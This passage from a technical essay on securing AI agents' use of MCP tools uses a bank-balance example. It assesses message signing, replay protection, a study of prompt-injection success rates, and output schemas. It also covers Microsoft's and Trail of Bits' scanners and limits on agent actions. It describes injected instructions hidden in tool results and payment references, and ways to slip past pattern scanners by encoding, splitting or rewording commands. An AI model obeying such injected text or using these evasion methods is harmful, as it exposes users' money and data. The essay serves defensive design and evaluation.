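| A false balance from the bank's own server | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The fifth row describes the attack on oatpp-mcp, in which the server sent the victim its genuine response to the attacker's request. MCPS would not reliably have stopped this, because the response would have had a valid signature, a recent timestamp and a new nonce, and the attacker could have guessed the id.

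MCPS has no field for a request hash. A client can get much of the benefit by choosing random request ids, as JFrog advised, because the signature covers the id. This protection is weaker if the attacker can read the client's requests and has his own access to the server, because he can then send a different request with the same id and pass the signed response to the client.

Even a request hash proves only that the bank's server answered this request. If the server took the balance from an hour-old copy of its database, the signature is valid but the balance is out of date.

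The bank can run the same checks on requests. It would reject a second copy of a payment order because it has already recorded the nonce. But a legitimate retry has a new nonce and would pass, so the bank still needs the payment reference to detect duplicate payments.

### Old results in the host's own history

The assistant can also use the 09:00 balance when there is no attacker. The figure is still in the model's context at 09:04, so the model may answer from it instead of calling `get_balance`. The assistant can also use an old balance if the host caches results or the user reopens yesterday's conversation.

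No new message arrives in these cases, so none of the checks runs. If the host ran the MCPS checks again on the stored message, they would fail, because after a few minutes the timestamp is too old, and before that the nonce record makes the message look like a replay. The host could verify the signature alone, but this would only confirm that the bank once reported 2,140 euros.

A rule in the host's code fixes this. The host can keep the signed time with every result and, before it allows `transfer_money`, require a balance from a call made after the user asked for the payment. The stored result may still be fine for a question about last month's spending.

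### The AttestMCP experiment

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, combined message authentication with other defences and tested the combination. AttestMCP has five parts:

- A certificate from an outside authority lists what a server may do.
- Each message has an HMAC.
- Each message also has a timestamp and a nonce. Messages are valid for 30 seconds, and the client remembers 1,000 nonces per server.
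- The client labels requests that come from a server, so that they don't look like the user's.
- Data can pass from one server to another only with the user's permission.

The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing collections of attacks on agents, and wrote 137 themselves. Four of the five test servers handled files, code repositories, a database and Slack messages, and the fifth was built to misbehave. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

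For comparison, they also gave the models equivalent tools as direct function calls, without MCP. They kept the prompts and hostile texts the same and added a delay to match MCP's.

| Attack | Without MCP | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data that a server retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influences the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
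| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Sampling is an MCP feature that lets a server ask the client's model to write text. An attacker can use it to send the model a prompt that looks like the user's. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), the July 2026 revision deprecates sampling, so the most successful attack in the table relies on a feature that new software should no longer adopt.

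AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message when the client had to check the certificate from scratch, and 2.4 milliseconds when it had already done so. Delays with a from-scratch check exceeded 21.7 milliseconds in 1% of cases. The listed steps don't account for the total delay, with medians of 4.2 milliseconds for checking the certificate, 0.3 for computing the HMAC and 0.1 for looking up the nonce.

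### Doubts about the baseline

The abstract gives the increase due to MCP as 23–41%, but the table shows increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The cause is also unclear, since the tools, prompts and hostile texts were identical and a model should receive much the same content with or without MCP.

Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest gap to MCP's lack of isolation between servers. But functions called directly also return their results to a single model, unless the researchers separated them in a way the paper doesn't describe. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that MCP itself doubles the success of attacks.

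All three models date from 2024, and later ones differ widely in how well they resist such attacks, as Shaikh and Montaruli found.

### How much message authentication contributed

The fall from 52.8% to 12.4% reflects all five defences together. The researchers never tested the HMAC alone, and it probably contributed little. An HMAC detects changes made to messages on the connection, where their attacker has no access. The attacker instead controls a server or plants text in data that a server retrieves. A hostile server can compute a valid HMAC for its own messages, and an honest server will compute one for messages that contain the planted text.

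The results for manipulated responses suggest the same conclusion. If the manipulation had happened in transit, the HMAC should have detected every case, but 14.2% of the attacks still succeeded.

Isolation explains much more. A separate table in the paper gives the effect of different rules on attacks across servers:

| Rule for data passing between servers | Attack success | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
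| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, but its 8.7% attack rate exactly matches the result for the strict rule. If the researchers used the strict rule, the low attack rate came with a loss of about a third of completed tasks. With the default rule, the attack rate would be 31.7%. They also assumed that users would read every permission request carefully, but acknowledge that real users may click "Allow" out of habit.

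The researchers attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to instructions in data that an honest server retrieved. AttestMCP also doesn't protect against an authorised server that returns malicious content, a compromised certificate authority or a user who approves a hostile server. The researchers did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

### What the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI recommend

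The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance published in May 2026, recommends signatures inside the JSON message because MCP itself can't verify a message's integrity. The guidance also calls for expiry times, replay protection, and cryptographically binding requests to "time and context", but it doesn't define the fields or specify how to bind a response to its request.

The NSA traces some replay risk to access tokens. MCP doesn't require servers to rotate or revoke them, so a stolen token can remain useful. The NSA's guidance cites Maloyan and Namiot on this point and is therefore not fully independent of their work. The NSA also tells developers to treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if they have vetted the tool, and that advice still applies when the output has a valid signature.

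The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) comes from an industry project whose contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google and IBM. It lists missing integrity checks as a cause of replay, spoofing and poisoned results, and classifies this as a conventional security problem rather than one specific to MCP.

To prevent token replay, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends short-lived tokens with DPoP, a standard that requires the client to prove it holds a private key when it presents its token. A thief with only the token can't use it. DPoP protects the bank from a false client, but the response containing the balance is still unsigned. The coalition says organisations must sign the server's code, but it recommends signing returned data only "when supported".

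Both documents predate the July 2026 revision. They support signing in principle, but neither endorses MCPS or reports a test of signed messages.

### Who issues and withdraws the keys

A signature is only as reliable as the client's knowledge of the signer's key. Sharif answers that anyone can run a trust authority, which avoids dependence on a single company, and compares this arrangement to the certificate system behind TLS. But browsers come with a list of certificate authorities, while MCPS has no such list, so host developers or users would have to decide whose passports to accept.

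A bank that already has a TLS certificate would also need a passport. Sharif prefers a new format because JSON is simpler and more familiar to MCP developers than the format of TLS certificates. However, the new format requires a second system for issuing, renewing and withdrawing keys.

MCPS requires a check for withdrawn passports only at L4 and skips it by default at lower levels. The passports in the draft's examples are valid for about six months, so without the check a thief could use a stolen key for up to that long. At L4, the client must reject a passport if it can't reach the authority and has no recent answer stored, so an outage could stop the agent within minutes.

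AttestMCP would have companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains run the certificate authorities and recognise each other's certificates. In an emergency, they would have to revoke a compromised certificate within four hours. The developer of an open-source server could get a certificate by proving his identity and his control of an account on a package registry. The developer of `postmark-mcp` might have qualified, since he controlled his own npm account.

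Maloyan and Namiot also don't explain how the client and server agree on a key for the HMAC, and the example certificate doesn't contain one.

Many operators may never sign their messages. Sharif's draft cites a scan of 518 MCP servers in which 41% had no authentication, and operators who haven't set up a login are unlikely to manage signing keys. The draft credits the scan to TapAuth, but razashariff's blog post *We submitted MCPS to the IETF* calls it "our audit".

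The proponents answer that adoption can be gradual. Software without MCPS ignores the extra field, and AttestMCP can start by only warning about unsigned servers. But an interceptor can exploit this. If he removes the `mcps` entries from both sides' first messages, each side may conclude that the other doesn't support signing and continue without it.

Sharif's defence is a signed confirmation of the handshake, but if both sides believe signing is unavailable, neither has a reason to send one, so the client has to require a minimum trust level. AttestMCP handles this better because its client remembers that a server has used credentials before and warns if they are later missing. Neither method protects a client's first connection to a server if the client doesn't expect a signature.

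### Delay and shared records

Signing takes little computing time. Maloyan and Namiot compare AttestMCP's 8.3-millisecond delay with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds that a model typically needs to respond. The comparison is fair for an agent that makes a few calls, but the delay is about two-thirds of the 12.4 milliseconds that their local MCP calls took. MCPS adds about 280 bytes to each message, but its draft gives no timings.

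The nonce record also needs little memory. A server that receives 100 messages a second and stores each nonce for six minutes holds 36,000 of them, or less than 600 kilobytes of random values. But as with redemption IDs, every machine behind the same address has to check the same record. MCPS would therefore bring back some of the shared storage that the July 2026 revision was meant to avoid, and would require it for every message rather than only for operations that must not happen twice.

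An attacker could also try to fill the record. Sharif recommends limiting the rate of messages and, as a last resort, deleting the entries that have gone unused longest. If the server deletes nonces that are still inside the time window, it can no longer recognise copies of the messages that carried them. For payments, it is safer to reject new requests until there is room.

### Gateways that change messages

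If a gateway only keeps a log, as the Coalition for Secure AI suggests, signatures cause no difficulty. It can read a message and pass it on unchanged, and reordering the JSON fields is harmless because of the canonical form. Under the July 2026 revision, noze explains, gateways can route messages by the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. They can therefore leave the signed body unchanged. The signature doesn't cover these headers, so the server has to check that they agree with the body.

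A gateway that removes card numbers from a bank's tool results invalidates the bank's signature. The gateway can check that signature, edit the result and sign the new version with its own key. The client can then verify what the gateway sent, but not what the bank sent. Forwarding the original as well would solve this, but it would reveal the card numbers.

MCPS has a further problem with gateways that have their own address. The client must reject a passport whose origin differs from the address it connected to, so it would reject the bank's passport even if the gateway had changed nothing. The gateway therefore has to use its own passport, and the client must trust the gateway completely. The client can use the bank's signatures only if the gateway intercepts traffic that the client sends to the bank's address. The signatures then expose a dishonest gateway operator, which TLS can't do.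 The optional link to the TLS connection would have to stay off, because the gateway has separate connections to the client and the bank.

The draft has no rules for gateways. The obvious addition would be to let a client accept the bank's passport through a gateway that the user's company has approved.

### A server that signs its own false results

If the bank's server reports 2,140 euros when the account holds 140, the server's signature makes the false balance look more official. An intruder who controls the server can sign messages with the same key. Sharif recommends special hardware that never reveals the private key, but the intruder can still have the hardware sign false results while he controls the server.

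Sharif concedes that a signature shows who sent a message, not whether its content is safe. He argues that signatures are still worth having because a signed message can later serve as evidence. If the assistant relied on a false balance and the rent payment bounced, the user could prove that the bank's key had signed the figure. An HMAC wouldn't prove this, because the client holds the same key.

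The evidence is only useful if the host keeps the whole signed response, the bank's passport and the original request. A response that contains only an amount and "id 2" doesn't establish which account the user asked about. If the response also contains a hash of the request, the bank can't plausibly claim to have answered a different question. Storing these records long-term reduces the user's privacy, as Sharif acknowledges, because they also prove what the user asked and when.

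## Checking what a tool returns

A result with a valid signature can still contain a false balance, so the host also has to check the content. Ordinary code can check data such as amounts and dates, while text needs a scanner that looks for hostile instructions.

### Output schemas and structured results

If `get_balance` returns the sentence "Household account: 2,140.00 EUR", code has to take the sentence apart before it can check the amount. A tool can instead return named fields in `structuredContent` and declare their form in an output schema. The schema for `get_balance` might look like this:

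```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "account": { "type": "string" },
    "balance": { "type": "number", "minimum": -500, "maximum": 50000 },
    "currency": { "enum": ["EUR"] },
    "as_of": { "type": "string" },
    "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["account", "balance", "currency", "as_of"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Without the last setting, JSON Schema accepts fields that the schema doesn't define. A server could then add a field called `next_steps` and fill it with instructions, and the response would still conform.

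Output schemas are optional in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol. If a tool has one, the server MUST return structured results that conform to it, and the client SHOULD check that they do. A hostile server can ignore this requirement, so the user's protection depends on a check that the client may skip.

The schema also covers only `structuredContent`. To support older clients, a tool should repeat the data as text in the `content` field, but the schema doesn't constrain that text. A server could put 140 euros in the structured part and 2,140 euros in the text. If the host checks only the structured part but shows the model the text, the model gets unchecked data. It is safer for the host to build the model's text from the fields it has checked.

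An invented error like CyberArk's would also reach the model without a schema check. The specification's example of a tool error contains only text, and clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct its request.

The server also writes the schema, so a dishonest server can declare one that accepts anything. For the few tools that influence payments, the host's developer can write a stricter schema and use it instead.

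### What the July 2026 revision loosened

Earlier revisions required every structured result to be an object with named fields, so a tool that returned a list of hourly forecasts had to wrap the list in an object. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) proposed removing this restriction. It reports that FastMCP, a popular Python toolkit, had its own system for wrapping and unwrapping results, and that in one case a schema broke every tool on a server.

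Structured results can now be any JSON value, including a list or a single number. Schemas can also contain alternatives and conditions, such as a rule that a savings account can't have a negative balance. Older clients may reject a list or a number, so the proposal requires servers to include a text copy for them to use, but no schema covers that text.

McBride and Hungerford wrote that implementations MUST validate all inputs and outputs, but the published page only recommends output checks for clients.

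More expressive schemas bring risks of their own because a schema can use `$ref` to refer to another schema, possibly at a web address. If a client fetched such addresses automatically, a hostile tool definition could make it contact a machine inside a company's network or download an enormous file. The proposal therefore forbids automatic fetching. A developer may offer it as an option, but it must be off by default and should have limits on hosts, file size and time. The client should reject a schema with an unresolved external reference rather than treat it as accepting any data. The ban also helps with pinning, since a server could otherwise change the schema at the address without changing the definition's fingerprint.

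The other risk is a schema so complicated that checking a result against it ties up the client's processor. The proposal recommends a limit on the depth of the schema, the number of schemas inside it or the time spent on each check, but gives no figures.

### Four checks on one balance

Suppose the user asks for the household balance at 09:04 on Friday, when the account holds 140 euros. The host's code can check the result in four ways:

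1. **Form.** The required fields are present and have the right types.
2. **Range.** The balance is between -500 euros, the overdraft limit, and 50,000 euros.
3. **Request.** The result names the account the user asked about, and its time is no earlier than the call, with some allowance for inaccurate clocks.
4. **Independent record.** The balance is within 20 euros of the figure in the user's budgeting program.

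| Result | Form | Range | Request | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text "2,140.00 EUR" in place of a number | Fails | | | |
| 40,000,000 euros | Passes | Fails | | |
| 9,800 euros, from the savings account | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
| 2,140 euros, a genuine result from 09:00 | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
| 2,140 euros, invented, with the right account and time | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
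| 140 euros, with an instruction in `note` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The request check catches bugs, old messages replayed without edits, and mix-ups between accounts. It does little against a dishonest server, because a server that invents a balance can also fill in the right account name and time.

A narrower range would catch the invented 2,140 euros. A host that allowed a change of at most 1,000 euros since the previous day would reject a jump from 140 to 2,140, but it would also reject a correct figure on payday if the salary raised the balance by more than 1,000 euros.

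An instruction in the `note` field, such as one telling the model to forward the account details to a stranger, passes all four checks because the balance is correct and any string of up to 200 characters is a valid `note`. The host can prevent this by giving the model only the balance, or by accepting only fixed values such as "open" and "frozen" in `note`. Neither method works for a tool whose purpose is to return free text, such as emails, web pages or payment references.

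### Microsoft's gateway

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification from the team behind the Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of security software for agents. The gateway sits between an agent and its MCP servers. It intercepts each result after the server has sent it and before the agent receives it, and scans for five things:

- tags that imitate a system's own instructions
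- commands to the model, such as telling it to ignore what it has read before
- passwords, API keys and other credentials
- personal data, including email addresses and card numbers
- web addresses with sensitive-looking data attached

The operator chooses what happens after a match. By default, the gateway blocks the whole result. It can instead remove the dangerous parts and pass on the rest, or pass on everything and record the threat. If the scanner fails, the gateway must treat the result as unsafe.

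Blocking by default can disrupt legitimate use. A tool that looks up a colleague's email address would trigger the rule on personal data every time it worked properly. A stranger could also make a user's transaction list unavailable by sending the user one cent with a suspicious phrase as the payment reference.

When a tool takes an action, blocking its response comes too late to stop that action. If `transfer_money` has paid the rent and the gateway then rejects the confirmation, the agent may treat the payment as failed and try again. The bank still needs a unique payment reference to avoid paying twice.

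### Which parts Microsoft has implemented

The draft says that all of the toolkit's software kits MUST conform to it, but the published code differs.

| | Draft specification | Rust scanner, version 3.7.0 | .NET package, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation tags | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commands to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspicious web addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
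| Personal data | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Response to a match | Blocks by default | Removes the match | Removes the match by default |

The Rust column comes from the source code of Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*. The .NET column comes from Microsoft's *Announcing Agent Governance Toolkit MCP Extensions for .NET* (2026). Both are public previews. For Python, Microsoft's *NSA MCP Alignment* (2026) points to an already implemented response scanner that also covers personal data.

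A scanner protects the agent only if something calls it. Microsoft's April 2026 self-assessment, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, found several detectors in the toolkit that worked on their own but weren't connected to anything that enforced their findings. One detector of hostile instructions checked the agent's input but not tool results. In the path most integrations used, the step after a tool call never blocked anything. These findings concern version 1.1.0 and parts of the toolkit other than the MCP response scanner. Still, a developer should send a harmless test phrase through the finished agent to see whether the scanner reacts.

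The .NET package also differs from the gateway in the draft in that it runs inside the MCP server, where it cleans results before they leave. An honest bank can use it to remove instructions that strangers put in payment references, but a hostile operator has no reason to install it. A user who wants protection from the operator needs a scanner on the host's side. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* notes that most MCP software kits leave the host application to check results.

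### What a pattern scanner changes

The Rust scanner uses fixed patterns, so its code shows how it would treat a given text. It deletes tags that imitate system messages, along with everything inside them. For commands, it replaces only the few words that match a pattern.

| Text in the bank's result | What the scanner does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "You must renew your card by 1 December" | Replaces "You must" | An honest message becomes harder to read |
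| An order to the model that begins with "You must" | Replaces "You must" | The rest of the order reaches the model |
| "Payment posted", with a link to the receipt | Removes the link | The user loses the receipt |
| A polite request to confirm the user's identity on a fake website | Nothing | The model reads the request |
| A balance of 2,140 euros when the account holds 140 | Nothing | The model uses the false balance |

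The link to the receipt disappears because the scanner removes web addresses from any text that contains one of six terms, including "send" and "post". It matches these terms even inside longer words such as "posted". The scanner leaves the fake website's address in place if neither the request nor the address contains any of the six terms.

In structured results, the scanner checks each string separately and leaves numbers alone. Because it doesn't check strings together, an attacker can get a command past it by splitting the command across two fields. The scanner can also rewrite field names, and if it changes one that the schema requires, the cleaned result no longer conforms. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrail* documentation describes another gateway that is stricter. It can mask text inside a string, but it blocks the result if the suspicious match is in a field name or a number.

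### Quarantine in mcp-context-protector

A third option is to hold a suspect result until a person has looked at it. mcp-context-protector, the wrapper that pins tool definitions, can do this, but only if the user starts it with a scanner such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, as the documentation from Trail of Bits explains. A copy of the documentation on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, describes the procedure:

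1. The wrapper has the scanner check every tool response for hostile instructions.
2. If the scanner finds any, the wrapper saves the response in a quarantine file on the user's computer.
3. The host receives a message with the scanner's output in place of the response.
4. The user opens the saved response with a command in a terminal and decides whether to release it to the host.

Unlike Microsoft's approach, quarantine preserves the original result. A false alarm takes some of the user's time but doesn't delete any of a legitimate result. The user can also see the whole hostile message, whereas automatic removal may leave part of it in the model's context.

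While a result is quarantined, an agent that works overnight has to wait or continue without it. A balance that the user releases after an hour may be out of date, so the host should call `get_balance` again before a payment. The quarantine file may also contain private emails or account details, so the user has to protect it like any other copy of them. The scanner's developers also need to keep hostile text out of its output, because the model reads that output.

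The wrapper has access only to the messages between the host and one server. Trail of Bits acknowledges that without the full conversation, the wrapper can't determine whether a call fits what the user asked for. For example, an instruction to email a document might be an attack or part of the user's own plan, depending on the conversation. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck component makes this comparison, but it needs the conversation history, so the host would have to run it.

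### Detection rates and attackers who adapt

Microsoft's self-assessments list what its scanners can and can't recognise, but give no detection or false alarm rates. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, which compares the toolkit with a public list of MCP risks, says that encoded, split or reworded instructions get past the scanners' patterns.

According to the April assessment, the toolkit's general detector recognises known English phrases and can decode Base64. It misses paraphrases, other languages and simple disguises such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Microsoft recommends LlamaFirewall for paraphrases and other languages, because it uses a trained model as well as fixed patterns.

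The Rust code is public, so an attacker can find these gaps by running the scanner on his own computer and rewording an instruction until it passes. He can do the same with a trained model if he can get a copy, although finding a suitable wording may take longer. Because he only sends messages that have already passed, a detection rate measured on a fixed collection of old attacks is weak evidence of how often a scanner would catch him. A useful test has to let the attacker try again after each failure.

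False alarms matter more for results than for definitions, because every call produces a new result. If a scanner wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless results, as Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner did with tool descriptions, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day for an agent that read 200 harmless results. Someone who has to review that many every day will probably start to release flagged results unread. Operators can reduce the number of false alarms by making the scanner less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks.

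### Limits on what the agent may do next

The host can also restrict what the agent does after reading untrusted text. Suppose a stranger sends one cent with an instruction to pay 5,000 euros into his account. The scanner misses the instruction, and the model follows it. If the host's code allows `transfer_money` only to payees the user has saved, and only up to 1,000 euros, the code blocks the call. This doesn't depend on detecting the instruction, so rewording it doesn't help the stranger.

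The gateway in Microsoft's Python tutorial *MCP Security Gateway* applies limits of this kind before each call. It checks whether the tool is forbidden, whether it is on the list of permitted tools, whether its arguments contain dangerous patterns and whether the agent has reached its call limit. Finally, it asks a person to approve sensitive tools. If the developer hasn't provided a way to ask, the gateway blocks the call.

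The gateway's lists don't change after a suspicious result. A host could add a rule that depends on what the model has read. Once a conversation contains text that a stranger could have written, the host would ask the user before the model pays a new payee, emails a new address or accesses private files. The rule has to be in the host's code, where the model can't change it. To work without the restriction, the user could start a new conversation without the stranger's text.

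The rule also has to cover tools that seem only to read data. A web search sends the search terms to another company, so a hostile instruction could leak the user's account number by having the model include it in a search.

These limits interfere with legitimate tasks. If the user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's invoice from an email, the account number comes from text the host treats as untrusted. The user then has to compare the number with another source, such as an earlier invoice, and approve the payment by hand. An assistant that reads email all day would almost always be under these limits.

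In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, agents completed about a third fewer tasks when they were banned from passing data between servers. Asking the user instead preserved most of the agents' usefulness but let far more attacks through.

Badly written rules can block legitimate calls. One pattern in Microsoft's gateway is meant to detect card numbers in a tool's arguments and matches four groups of four digits. A German bank account number, as usually printed, also contains four such groups in a row, so the gateway would block a rent payment to that account. Another pattern blocks any text between backticks, which programmers routinely use to mark code in messages. Operators should test such rules on a few weeks of ordinary calls before enforcing them.

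Limits on actions don't help against a false balance, because the 900-euro rent payment goes to a saved payee and stays below the 1,000-euro limit. Only the comparison with the budgeting program would stop the payment.
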